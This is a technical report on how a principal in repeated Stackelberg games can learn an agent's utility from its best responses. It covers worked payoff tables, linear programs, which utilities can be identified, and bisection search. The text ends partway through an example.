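# Learning an agent's utility from its responses in repeated Stackelberg games

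## The game when the principal knows what the agent wants

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the principal (or leader), publicly commits to a way of playing, and a second player, the agent (or follower), sees the commitment and chooses a response. For example, a police force that randomizes its patrols at an airport is a principal, because an attacker can watch the patrols for weeks before picking a target. The classical theory gives the principal's best commitment, but it requires the agent's utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Real principals often don't know this function. If the game is repeated, the principal can try different commitments and infer what the agent wants from its responses. How far that inference can go, and how long it takes, depends on what the principal would do if it knew the utility function, so this report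 covers that case first.

The model goes back to 1934, when the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg took Cournot's 1838 duopoly, in which two firms choose their output at the same time, and let one firm choose first. Suppose the price is 5,000 minus total output and each unit costs 1,000 to make. Firms that choose simultaneously earn about 1.78 million each. A firm that moves first produces 2,000 units, its rival does best to produce 1,000, and the first mover earns 2 million to the rival's 1 million. Committing to a probability distribution over actions is more powerful than committing to a single action. The report *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) and the later article *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) analyse the value of such commitment in general two-player games.

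### A two-by-two game, solved by hand

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game, which this report calls the worked game, to explain the advantage of commitment. The principal plays Up or Down, the agent plays Left or Right, and each cell lists the principal's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that neither player can commit and both choose at once. Up earns the principal one unit more than Down whatever the agent does, so the principal plays Up. The agent can work this out, so it plays Left. Each player gets 1. Up and Left form the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

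Now suppose the principal commits to a single action. If it commits to Up, nothing changes. If it commits to Down, the agent prefers Right, and the principal earns 2, double its payoff in the simultaneous game, where it would never choose Down. Merely announcing Down would not achieve this, because the principal would gain 1 by playing Up instead. The agent would foresee that, and play would return to Up and Left. The agent also has to see the commitment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a player is not a leader if the follower cannot observe its policy.

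The principal can do better still by committing to a mixture. Let p be the probability of Up. The agent's expected payoff is p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so Right is a best response when p is at most 1/2 and Left is a best response when p is at least 1/2. The principal earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p when the agent plays Right, and only p when the agent plays Left. The set of possible commitments is the interval from 0 to 1, and the agent's behaviour cuts it into two pieces:

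```
p = 0                      p = 1/2                      p = 1
  |---- agent plays Right ----|---- agent plays Left ----|

principal earns 2 + p             principal earns p
  2.0  rising to  2.5         |   0.5  rising to  1.0
```

These two pieces are the best-response regions of Right and Left. In both regions, the principal wants p as large as possible. This gives p = 1/2 and a payoff of 2.5 in the region for Right, and p = 1 and a payoff of 1 in the region for Left. The best commitment is therefore an even mixture of Up and Down. Its payoff of 2.5 is the game's Stackelberg value, the most that a principal who knows the agent's utility can earn per round from one fixed commitment.

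The agent sees the odds of the principal's coin and must respond before it lands. If the principal tossed the coin first and then committed to the result, the agent would see Up or Down before responding. The principal would then earn 1 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. As Conitzer notes, no such lottery over pure commitments can average more than 2, since the average cannot exceed the best outcome.

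The agent earns 1 in the Nash equilibrium, 1 when the principal commits to Down, and 0.5 when the principal commits to the even mixture. When the principal switches from Down to the even mixture, it gains 0.5 and the agent loses the same amount. An agent that understood this would have reason to prefer that the principal knew less about what it wants.

At p = 1/2 the agent is indifferent, and the solution above has it choose Right. That is the standard tie-breaking convention: among its best responses, the agent picks the one that the principal likes most. The convention sounds generous, but it does little work in this game. A principal that distrusts it can commit to p = 0.499, which makes Right strictly better for the agent, and earn 2.499. What the convention secures is that a best commitment exists at all. Without it, the principal could get as close to 2.5 as it liked and never reach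 it. (The nudge does need room. If an agent action were a best response only at a single commitment, and never strictly preferred anywhere nearby, the principal would depend on the agent's goodwill.)

### One linear program per agent action

In a larger game, the principal has m actions and the agent has n. Write U(i, j) for the principal's payoff and V(i, j) for the agent's payoff when the principal plays i and the agent plays j. A commitment is a list of probabilities x₁, …, x_m that sum to 1. The principal wants the commitment that maximizes its expected payoff, given that the agent will best-respond to it. As the commitment changes, the agent's best response can jump from one action to another, so the principal's payoff is a discontinuous and non-convex function of its commitment, as *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) points out. Methods that improve a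 solution in small steps can fail badly on such a function.

Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to avoid the problem. Fix the agent's action in advance, say action j, and look only at commitments to which j is a best response. Among these, find the one that pays the principal most:

```
maximize     Σᵢ xᵢ · U(i, j)
subject to   Σᵢ xᵢ · [V(i, j) − V(i, k)] ≥ 0    for every other agent action k
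             Σᵢ xᵢ = 1   and every xᵢ ≥ 0
```

This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear, and computers can solve it quickly. The first line of constraints means that the agent does not prefer k to j. The principal solves one program for each of the agent's n actions, discards those with no solution (a program has none if its action is never a best response), and keeps the commitment with the highest value.

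In the worked game, the principal solves two linear programs, one for each agent action. For Right, the principal maximizes 2 + p subject to (1 − p) − p ≥ 0, which gives p = 1/2 and a value of 2.5. For Left, the principal maximizes p subject to p − (1 − p) ≥ 0, which gives p = 1 and a value of 1, the Nash outcome again. The principal chooses p = 1/2 because the first program has the higher value.

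The constraints can also be read geometrically, and most of the theory of learning relies on this reading. Each inequality divides the space of commitments along a hyperplane, on which the agent is indifferent between j and k. With two principal actions this boundary is a point, as at p = 1/2; with three it is a line across a triangle. The commitments that satisfy all of action j's inequalities form its best-response region, which is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as an interval or a polygon. Together the n regions cover the whole space. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, therefore write the principal's problem as a maximum of maxima, in which the principal finds the best commitment within each region and then chooses the best region. Because the objective is linear within a region, a best commitment lies at one of the region's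 corners.

The linear programs find the exact optimal commitment in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff tables. Checking every point on a grid of commitments would give only an approximate answer, and with ten principal actions and probabilities in steps of one hundredth, the grid would have more than four trillion points. Even the simultaneous version of the game appears harder to solve, since nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game.

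*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) merges the n programs into a single program whose variables are the probabilities of whole outcomes (Up and Right, Down and Right, and so on). It is as if the principal drew an outcome, told the agent which action to take and played its own part. The constraints require only that the agent cannot gain by ignoring the advice. With two players, this extra freedom does not help the principal, because some optimal solution always gives the agent the same advice and so amounts to committing to a mixture. The merged program also gives a short proof of von Stengel and Zamir's result that the principal does at least as well by committing as in its best correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibrium is a solution concept for simultaneous games in which a mediator advises both players. Adding constraints that make the principal willing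 to follow the plan too turns the merged program into one for the principal's best correlated equilibrium, and the result follows because extra constraints cannot raise a maximum.

We can also show more simply that committing never leaves the principal worse off than in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the principal commits to its own strategy from any equilibrium. Every action the agent was using is still a best response, and the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so the principal earns at least as much as before. The principal must be able to commit to a mixed strategy, because anyone who commits to Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors will lose. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, even the optimal commitment earns only the equilibrium payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of these conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

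### Why the best commitment sits on an edge

The even mixture in the worked game is optimal, but a slightly higher p sharply reduces the principal's payoff, from 2.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.51 at p = 0.51. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* analyzes a similar game in which the principal earns 3 + p when p is below one half and 1 + p when it is above. The optimum of 3.5 is again at the discontinuity.

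The corner property explains why this is common. A corner of a best-response region is either a pure commitment, with all the probability on one action, or a point on a boundary where the agent is indifferent between two of its actions. When the best commitment is a mixture, it therefore generally sits on such a boundary, where the agent is only just willing to cooperate. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that in almost all games an optimal commitment is stable exactly when it is pure. Unstable here means that an agent willing to make a small sacrifice can do the principal a large harm. In the worked game at p = 0.49, the agent earns 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so by choosing Left it gives up 0.02 and reduces the principal's payoff from 2.49 to 0.49.

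A cautious principal can protect itself against an agent that doesn't always choose its best response. Suppose the agent might choose any response whose payoff is within 0.1 of the best, and the principal plans for the one that is worst for it. Left gives the agent 1 − 2p less than its best response, so the principal should keep p just below 0.45 to rule Left out, which earns it almost 2.45. In this game, the protection lowers the principal's payoff only slightly, but the principal can work out how much it needs only because it knows the agent's payoffs.

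The principal cannot predict the drop at one half from the slope of its payoff, because both pieces, 2 + p and p, rise at the same rate. A principal that started at Down and raised p gradually would earn more at every step until it went past one half and lost 2 units at once. If it kept raising p, it would end at p = 1 with a payoff of 1, a local optimum that is no better than having no power to commit.

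### Taking the agent's payoffs away

The analysis so far assumes that the principal knows V. In airport security, that would mean knowing how much an attacker values each terminal. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) calls the assumption that the principal knows the payoffs of every possible type of agent "rather unreasonable in practice", which seems right.

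A principal that does not know the agent's payoffs V cannot write the first line of constraints in the linear program, because their coefficients are V(i, j) − V(i, k). Those constraints set the boundaries of the regions over which the principal maximizes. The principal still knows its own payoffs U, so it can write every objective, and it still knows that probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. Given the regions, it could solve the n programs and compare their values. In the worked game, the principal would know that it earns 2 + p if the agent plays Right and p if the agent plays Left, but not the value of p at which the agent switches.

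Changing one of the agent's payoffs shows how much the principal can lose by not knowing them. Suppose the agent's payoff from Up and Left is 3 instead of 1. Left is now worth 3p to the agent and Right is still worth 1 − p, so the agent switches from Right to Left at p = 1/4, and the best commitment earns the principal 2.25. A principal that still believed in the old payoffs would commit to p = 1/2, the agent would play Left, and the principal would earn 0.5. If the payoff is 1/3 instead, the switch point rises to p = 3/4 and the best commitment earns 2.75, while committing to p = 1/2 earns 2.5. The principal therefore loses 1.75 by overestimating the switch point by 1/4, but only 0.25 by underestimating it by the same amount. A principal that must guess the switch point should guess low, and one that can experiment should expect to lose the most from commitments just above it.

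Experiments require repetition. The standard protocol, in the version with a single agent whose utility never changes, runs as follows in each of T rounds:

1. The principal commits to a probability distribution over its actions, and the agent sees it.
2. The agent plays a best response.
3. The principal observes which action the agent played.
4. The principal draws its own action from the distribution, and both players collect their payoffs.

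The principal observes only the agent's action, never the agent's payoff. How much of the utility function these actions can reveal is a separate question. Researchers measure success in two ways. Bacchiocchi and colleagues count queries, the rounds the principal spends trying out commitments before it can identify an optimal one, and ignore the principal's payoff during those rounds. Bollini and colleagues measure the Stackelberg regret, which is T times the Stackelberg value minus the principal's total payoff. A query far beyond the boundary may be informative but greatly reduce the principal's payoff, so a method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

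*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that the global optimum is easy to compute when the principal knows both payoff tables and ties are broken in its favour. When the agent's payoffs are unknown, the principal needs more information to reach even that benchmark. In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, the missing information is different. The principal knows the utility function of every type of agent it might face, so it can draw all the boundaries before the first round and has to learn only how often each type turns up.

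The protocol makes four assumptions about the agent, and much of the literature drops one of them to see which results no longer hold.

The agent is myopic, meaning that it maximizes its payoff in the current round and ignores how its response affects later rounds. It is exact, so it picks the better action even when the payoffs differ by only 0.02, as they do at p = 0.49. It is also unchanging, with the same utility function in every round and no habits learned from earlier ones. A best-responding agent answers each query independently of the others, whereas an agent that is itself learning, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* observes, carries its history from one interaction to the next. Finally, the agent is truthful, meaning that it responds according to its own utility function and not one it pretends to have.

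The first and last of these assumptions are closely related. An agent that cares only about the current round has no reason to respond falsely, because a false response can only lower its payoff in that round. An agent that looks ahead may gain from responding falsely. In the worked game, it gets 0.5 per round if the principal learns the truth and commits to the even mixture, but 1 per round if it can lead the principal to settle for Down.

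## What an agent's responses can and cannot reveal about its utility

The principal might hope to learn any of three things from the agent's actions alone. The hardest to learn is the agent's utility function, the whole table V. The response map, which gives the action the agent would play for every commitment, contains less information. The optimal commitment, a single probability distribution, contains even less.

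A principal that knows the agent's utility function can compute the response map, and from the response map it can find the optimal commitment by solving one linear program per region. In general, neither step can be reversed. Each query returns only one value of the response map, so no number of queries can distinguish two utility functions that produce the same map.

### Scale, shifts and actions the agent never plays

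Take the agent's payoff table, multiply every entry by the same positive number c, and then add to each row i a number μᵢ that depends only on the principal's action:

```
V'(i, j) = c · V(i, j) + μᵢ        with c > 0

Σᵢ xᵢ · V'(i, j)  =  c · Σᵢ xᵢ · V(i, j)  +  Σᵢ xᵢ · μᵢ
```

The second line gives the agent's expected payoff from action j under commitment x. Its last sum is the same for every j, so it doesn't affect which action is best, and neither does multiplying by a positive c. The agent therefore has the same best responses to every commitment under V' as under V.

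In an example from Tewolde's *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (2021), a player responds in the same way if all her payoffs are five times as large, or if she gets an extra 10 dollars whenever her opponent plays his third strategy. She cannot influence whether she gets the 10 dollars, so they give her no reason to act differently. More generally, her best responses stay the same if all her payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number and increased or decreased by an amount that depends only on her opponent's strategy. Tewolde also proves that, among rules that compute each new payoff from the old payoff in the same cell, only rules of this form preserve best responses in every game. A particular game may still allow other changes, and often does when the agent has three actions.

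In the worked game, let a > 0 be the agent's gain from playing Left instead of Right when the principal plays Up, and let b > 0 be its gain from playing Right instead of Left when the principal plays Down. If the principal plays Up with probability p, the agent's expected gain from playing Left instead of Right is pa − (1 − p)b, which is zero at p = b/(a + b).

| a | b | Agent switches at |
|---|---|---|
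| 1 | 1 | p = 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | p = 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | p = 3/4 |
| 1/3 | 1 | p = 3/4 |

The principal can locate the switching point as precisely as it likes, but this gives it only the ratio of a to b. It can distinguish an agent with gains (1, 1) from one with gains (1, 3), but not from one with gains (2, 2).

Responses reveal even less about an action that is never a best response. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of such an action, labelled Rare in this table. The principal's payoff again comes first.

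| | Rare | Usual |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

An exact agent plays Usual whatever the principal does, so the principal can infer that Rare gives the agent no more utility than Usual under either Top or Bottom. The agent's responses don't reveal the size of the shortfall, which could be 0.1 or 1,000. Against an exact agent the size is irrelevant, and the principal should always play Bottom for a payoff of 1.1. But if the agent plays Rare by mistake even slightly more often than once in a thousand rounds, Top becomes the better choice, because a mistake under Bottom lowers the principal's payoff so much. The probability of a mistake may well depend on the size of the shortfall.

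### When the response map is enough

The principal needs only the response map to choose a commitment against an exact agent, because the map supplies the regions for its linear programs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) makes the same observation and shows that approximate regions are good enough. Suppose the principal shrinks every region slightly, so that each point of the original region lies within distance d of the shrunken one, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If it optimizes over the shrunken regions, it loses at most d times its largest payoff in absolute value. In the worked game, shrinking the region for Right from p ≤ 0.5 to p ≤ 0.45 gives d = 0.1. The bound on the loss is 0.3, and the actual loss is 0.05.

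The response map is not enough for several other purposes, such as predicting how the agent will respond to payments. At p = 0.6, an agent with gains (1, 1) prefers Left to Right by 0.2, so any payment above 0.2 for playing Right will make it switch. An agent with gains (2, 2) needs a payment above 0.4.

Noisy choices raise the same difficulty. Agents with gains of (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (2, 2) have identical exact responses, but they behave differently when their choices are noisy. In the quantal response model with lambda equal to 1, an agent plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. At p = 0.6, the agent with gains (1, 1) then plays Right about 45% of the time, and the agent with gains (2, 2) about 40%. The safety margin against a careless agent also depends on scale. If the agent might choose any action within 0.1 of the best, the limit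 on p is 0.4 with gains of (0.5, 0.5), 0.45 with (1, 1) and 0.475 with (2, 2).

The agent's welfare is even harder to learn. Adding 10 to both of the agent's payoffs under Up in the worked game raises them to 11 for Up-Left and 10 for Up-Right. The agent still switches at p = 1/2. It originally preferred Down to the even mixture, but now it earns 1 under Down and 5.5 under the even mixture. The agent responds to every commitment the same way with either set of payoffs, so a principal that wanted to treat it well could not tell from its responses how to do so.

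An agent's responses to payments and its noisy responses both depend on the scale c, so either can help the principal learn it. Payments provide a unit of measurement, and the frequency of mistakes can indicate the size of payoff differences. Neither helps with the shifts μᵢ. Wu and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a row also leaves quantal responses unchanged. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let a principal pay agents for their actions, but still aim to learn the utility function only up to a term that the agent's own action does not affect, because nothing more is learnable. To find out whether the agent prefers Up or Down for its own sake, the principal would have to let the agent influence which one the principal plays, which a myopic agent can never do in the standard protocol.

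### Equivalence classes of payoff tables

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar call two payoff tables equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a shift for each row. Equivalent tables always give the same best responses, so a principal that knows only the agent's equivalence class can compute the optimal commitment. They also show that when the agent learns, any no-regret algorithm on one table has a corresponding no-regret algorithm on each equivalent table, so a principal that does not know the algorithm cannot, in general, tell the tables apart.

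A class can be described by a single normalized table, obtained by choosing one agent action as a reference, subtracting its column from every column, and dividing by the largest absolute difference between any two entries in the same row. The subtraction removes the row shifts and the division removes the scale. In the worked game, with Right as the reference, Left's column becomes (1, −1) for both gains (1, 1) and gains (2, 2). It becomes (1/3, −1) for both gains (1, 3) and gains (1/3, 1). The reference action is a best response wherever every normalized column has an expected value of zero or less, so the table directly gives the inequalities for that action's region.

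If the principal has only an estimate of the normalized table, it can tighten those inequalities by a margin that covers the estimation error and commit safely inside the region. A sufficiently accurate estimate also lets the principal identify which actions are never best responses. The exception is an action that ties for best at some commitments but is never strictly best. Its region has no volume, so any error, however small, can make the region appear empty. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar exclude this case by assumption. The assumption is mild because the case has probability zero when the payoffs are drawn at random.

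An agent's table has mn entries. Removing m row shifts and one scale leaves m(n − 1) − 1 numbers to specify its class. In the worked game this is one number, which the switching point gives, so the response map determines the class exactly. With more agent actions, two tables from different classes can have the same response map, so the principal may not even be able to learn the class.

### Three agent actions

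The agent in the worked game now has a third action, Middle, and its payoffs are as follows, where s and t are any positive numbers.

| Agent's payoffs | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | s | 0 | −3t |
| **Down** | −3s | 0 | t |

Under a commitment to Up with probability p, Left pays s(4p − 3), Middle pays 0 and Right pays t(1 − 4p). Left beats Middle when p is above 3/4, and Right beats Middle when p is below 1/4, whatever s and t are:

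```
p = 0        p = 1/4                 p = 3/4        p = 1
  |--- Right ---|-------- Middle --------|--- Left ---|
```

The class of this table takes three numbers to describe, but the principal can observe only two switching points. The missing number is the ratio of s to t, which determines the commitment where the agent is indifferent between Left and Right. That commitment is p = 1/2 if s = t and p = 5/8 if s = 3 and t = 1. The agent plays Middle at both, so the principal never sees it choose between Left and Right. If Middle became unavailable, the principal could not predict where the agent would switch. The principal also could not set payments to change the agent's action, because at p = 1/2 moving the agent from Middle to Left takes a payment of more than s, and moving it from Middle to Right takes more than t.

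None of this affects the choice of a commitment. Suppose the principal earns 2 + p when the agent plays Right and p when it plays Left or Middle. The optimal commitment is p = 1/4, which earns 2.25, and the principal can find it without learning the whole response map. Once the agent has played Right at p = 0, earning the principal 2, the principal knows that it can't do better with a commitment that leads the agent to play Left or Middle, which would earn at most 1. It can then search for the value of p at which the agent stops playing Right and ignore the switch at p = 3/4.

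Bacchiocchi and colleagues give an algorithm for the general problem that looks for boundaries without reconstructing the agent's payoffs. They prove that the regions with positive volume are sufficient for finding an optimal commitment. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar point out that the principal must still somehow locate the boundaries around the optimum.

With three principal actions, the principal can learn more from the agent's responses. The set of commitments is a triangle, and the boundaries are line segments across it. Call the agent's actions A, B and C, and write V_A, V_B and V_C for their columns in the payoff table, each a list of three numbers. On the boundary between A and B, the expected value of V_A − V_B is zero. If the principal locates that boundary, it learns the direction of V_A − V_B but not its length, so it can write the difference as α · e_AB, where e_AB is a known vector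 and α is an unknown positive number.

Now suppose the three regions meet at a point inside the triangle, with a stretch of boundary between each pair. The principal then learns three directions, and the three differences have to add up:

```
V_A − V_B = α · e_AB      V_B − V_C = β · e_BC      V_A − V_C = γ · e_AC

(V_A − V_B) + (V_B − V_C) = V_A − V_C

so     α · e_AB + β · e_BC = γ · e_AC
```

Setting γ = 1 fixes the overall scale. If e_AB and e_BC are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other, only one pair of values for α and β satisfies the last equation. (If two pairs did, subtracting one equation from the other would show that one of these vectors is a multiple of the other.) The principal therefore learns the relative sizes of all the payoff differences, and only the overall scale and the row shifts remain unknown.

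For example, suppose the agent tries to match the principal's action, and the principal doesn't know how much the agent values each match. The principal finds that the agent switches between A and B where x₁ = 2x₂, between B and C where x₂ = 3x₃, and between A and C where x₁ = 6x₃. These lines meet at the commitment (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). They show that the utility differences A − B, B − C and A − C have directions (1, −2, 0), (0, 1, −3) and (1, 0, −6). Their scales α, β and γ must make the first two differences add up to the third. With γ = 1, the first coordinate gives α = 1, and the second gives −2α + β = 0, so β = 2. The differences are therefore (1, −2, 0), (0, 2, −6) and (1, 0, −6). The agent gains twice as much from matching the principal's second action as from matching the first, and six times as much from matching the third.

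Morris and Ui (2003) give the general result in *Best Response Equivalence*, which is about when two games have the same best responses to all beliefs. A belief about an opponent's play has the same role in their theory as an announced commitment in a Stackelberg game. Best responses determine a player's payoffs up to scale and row shifts if two conditions hold. First, for any three actions, the difference between the first action's payoffs and the second's must be linearly independent of the difference between the first's and the third's. Second, every pair of actions must tie for best under some belief. Instead of every pair tying, it is enough to have a chain through all the actions in which each one ties for best with the next and with the next but one.

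Both results need a further regularity condition, which roughly says that where two regions meet, the boundary between them really limits each region. Tewolde notes that checking this condition requires knowing how the player ranks actions that are not best responses. A principal that sees only best responses doesn't know this.

With two principal actions and three agent actions, these conditions cannot all hold. Either one region lies between the other two, as Middle does, or all three regions meet at a single value of p. In the first case, the principal never observes a tie between the outer two actions. In the second, the payoff differences are all multiples of one another, so they are not linearly independent.

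Giving the principal three actions does not guarantee success either. Morris and Ui give an example with three actions on each side, shown here with the agent's actions as columns.

| Agent's payoffs | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | s | 0 | −2t |
| **Action 2** | −s | 0 | −t |
| **Action 3** | −2s | 0 | t |

Left beats Middle when x₁ ≥ x₂ + 2x₃, and Right beats Middle when x₃ ≥ x₂ + 2x₁. Adding the two inequalities shows that they cannot both hold, so the regions for Left and Right never touch, and the agent's responses do not reveal the ratio of s to t, as on the interval.

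Morris and Ui show that this happens whenever the agent's actions are levels of something with diminishing returns, such as effort or output. The regions then lie in order, and the principal can observe the agent switching only between neighbouring levels. Each step between neighbouring levels can be rescaled separately without changing the responses. With n levels, this leaves n − 2 ratios that the principal cannot learn. This gap is common in economic models because many of them assume diminishing returns.

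The principal could resolve this ambiguity if it could also see the agent's second choices. In *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*, Gilboa and Schmeidler give conditions under which complete rankings of a player's actions, one for each probability distribution over the other side's play, determine a payoff table almost uniquely. In the example with Left, Middle and Right, these rankings would show where Left overtakes Right while both are still worse than Middle, and that point gives the ratio of s to t.

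### Inferring utilities from data the principal did not choose

A neighbouring field, inverse game theory, also infers utilities from behaviour, but it usually starts from a fixed dataset. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) states the basic problem as finding utility parameters that make a record of joint actions consistent with an equilibrium. According to Wu and colleagues, Kuleshov and Schrijvers, who introduced the term "inverse game theory" in 2015, showed that computing utilities from a set of correlated equilibria is NP-hard unless the game has a known special structure. A fast general method therefore probably does not exist.

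Learning an agent's utility can be computationally hard, and the agent's responses may also not determine it. Suppose an observer watches the worked game played simultaneously, without commitment, and the principal plays Up and the agent plays Left in every round. The observer can infer that a is not negative, but it learns nothing about b, because the principal never plays Down. Without b, it cannot tell where the agent would switch, no matter how many more rounds it watches. A principal that can choose its commitments could commit to Down in the next round and then narrow the range of possible switching points.

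Zhang, Chen and colleagues criticise passive inference in general because the available behaviour is often not enough to determine preferences. They also object that the field tends to assume equilibrium play, although Nash equilibria are hard to compute. The Stackelberg protocol assumes less about the agent, which only has to respond well to a commitment it can see.

Variation in the data can partly replace well-chosen queries if it happens to be in the right directions. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) studies datasets in which an outside signal changes the players' circumstances from one observation to the next, and looks for parameters under which the observed play is approximately an equilibrium each time. It assumes that utilities are linear in the unknown parameters, and its guarantees apply to convex games.

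A principal that plans to use what it learns has another reason to choose its own queries. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work on learning to predict responses to commitments drawn from a fixed distribution. A predictor learned this way can be accurate on average but misplace a boundary that few of the sampled commitments come near, even if the optimal commitment lies on that boundary.

### Knowing the possible utility functions in advance

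In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the principal doesn't know which type of agent it faces, but it knows the possible types, the utility function of each and, in the classical version, a prior probability for each. It can therefore choose its commitment by solving an optimization problem, without querying the agent. Suppose the agent in the worked game switches either at p = 1/4 or at p = 3/4. Committing to p = 1/4 makes both types play Right and earns 2.25. Committing to p = 3/4 earns 2.75 from the type that switches at 3/4 and 0.75 from the other, so it earns more on average if the type that switches at 3/4 has a probability above 75%.

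If the principal has the list and faces the same agent in every round, it can identify the agent's type with one query at p = 1/2, where one type plays Left and the other plays Right. Without a list, the switching point could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the same query only halves the range. If nature draws a new type in every round, as in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, the principal learns little about the next agent by identifying the current agent's type.

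The limits on what responses reveal also apply to lists of types. If a list contains agents with gains (1, 1) and (2, 2), no commitment can distinguish them, so a principal that cares only about its own payoff can treat them as one type and add their probabilities.

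## Learning from exact best responses, one query at a time

A principal with no list of possible utility functions has to search for the boundaries where the agent's best response changes. The search is simplest when the agent is myopic, always best-responds and never changes, because what the principal learns about the response map from each response then stays true.

In the worked game, the principal needs to find only one number, the value of p at which the agent switches from Right to Left. If it has already seen the agent play Right at p = 0 and Left at p = 1, it can use bisection, repeatedly querying the midpoint of the range that contains the switching point and keeping the half in which the response changes.

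| Query | Response | Range that contains the switching point |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | Right | 1/2 to 1 |
| p = 3/4 | Left | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| p = 5/8 | Left | 1/2 to 5/8 |
| p = 9/16 | Left | 1/2 to 9/16 |

Each query halves the range, so k queries locate the switching point to within 2⁻ᵏ, and ten queries locate it to within 0.001. No other method does better in the worst case, because k queries with two possible responses each can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases. The principal should then commit to the lower end of the range, where it has seen the agent play Right. It earns 2 + p there, so it falls short of the Stackelberg value by at most 2⁻ᵏ per round. (In this game the first query happens to hit the optimal commitment, but the principal has no way of knowing that yet.)

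Bisection can find the switching point exactly if the agent's payoffs are numbers of limited length. Suppose the principal knows that the agent's gains a and b are whole numbers no larger than 10. The switching point b/(a + b) is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 20, and any two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/400 apart. After nine queries the range is 1/512 wide, so it contains only one such fraction, which must be the switching point. In the worked game, the range after nine queries runs from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/512, and the fraction is 1/2.

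### From a point to a hyperplane

With three or more principal actions, the boundary between two agent actions lies on a hyperplane instead of being a single point. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) gave the first method for this case. It finds points on the boundary by bisecting line segments between commitments with different responses, then solves for the hyperplane once it has enough points to determine it.

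Take again the agent that tries to match the principal's action and values the three matches at 1, 2 and 6. Its actions A, B and C pay it x₁, 2x₂ and 6x₃. The principal sees A at (1, 0, 0) and B at (0, 1, 0), bisects the segment between them, and finds that the response changes at (2/3, 1/3, 0). It then bisects a parallel segment on which x₃ is 0.04 and finds a change at (0.64, 0.32, 0.04). The boundary has an equation of the form c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ = 0, and the two points determine it up to scale:

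```
(2/3)c₁ + (1/3)c₂            = 0      gives c₂ = −2c₁
0.64c₁ + 0.32c₂ + 0.04c₃     = 0      gives c₃ = 0

boundary:  x₁ − 2x₂ = 0
```

With m principal actions, it takes m − 1 linearly independent points to determine a boundary.

The principal has to choose its segments carefully, because a third region can lie between the two ends. The matching agent plays A at (0.7, 0.3, 0) and C at (0, 0.5, 0.5), but it plays B at some points in between. Bisecting this segment does not find the boundary between A and C, and the principal learns nothing new if it has already found the boundaries on either side of B.

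Letchford and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping an overestimate of every region, which contains all the commitments that the known boundaries do not exclude. At first each overestimate is the whole set of commitments. As long as two of them overlap, the principal queries a point in the overlap. The agent can play only one action there, so at least one of the two actions, say A, is not its response. The principal then bisects the segment from this point to a commitment where it has seen the agent play A. Both ends lie in A's overestimate, which is convex, so the segment does not cross any known boundary of A's region. Since the agent stops playing A somewhere along the segment, the bisection must find a new boundary.

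To find the remaining points on the new boundary, the principal draws a very small random simplex around the point it has found. With three principal actions, this is a triangle with at least one corner on each side of the boundary, so the boundary crosses two of its edges. Binary search along those edges finds the two crossing points, which determine the line. With m principal actions, each boundary takes a number of queries proportional to mL, where L is the number of bits of precision, and there are at most n(n − 1)/2 boundaries between the agent's n actions.

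All of this assumes that the principal knows at least one commitment in every region. Letchford and colleagues find these commitments by querying at random, which makes their total cost of the order of

```
(1/ε) · n log n  +  m n² L
```

queries, where ε is the share of the commitment space taken up by the smallest region that the principal cares about. The second term is modest. The first grows without limit as regions shrink, and Letchford and colleagues simply ignore regions below the threshold ε, on the grounds that a solution in so small a region would be too unstable anyway.

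### A small region on a line and in a triangle

Suppose the agent in the worked game gets a third action, Safe, which always pays it 0.505. Left pays p and Right pays 1 − p, so Safe is the best response only when p is between 0.495 and 0.505. Suppose also that the principal earns 10 when the agent plays Safe. This is four times its best payoff from the other two actions, so the principal has a strong incentive to find this range of p.

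A random query lands in the region with a probability of 1%, and 300 random queries still miss it about 5% of the time. Bisection finds it much faster. If the principal starts at p = 1/2, it hits the region at once, but it doesn't depend on that luck. Suppose it starts at 0.4 instead and then bisects the range from 0.4 to 1:
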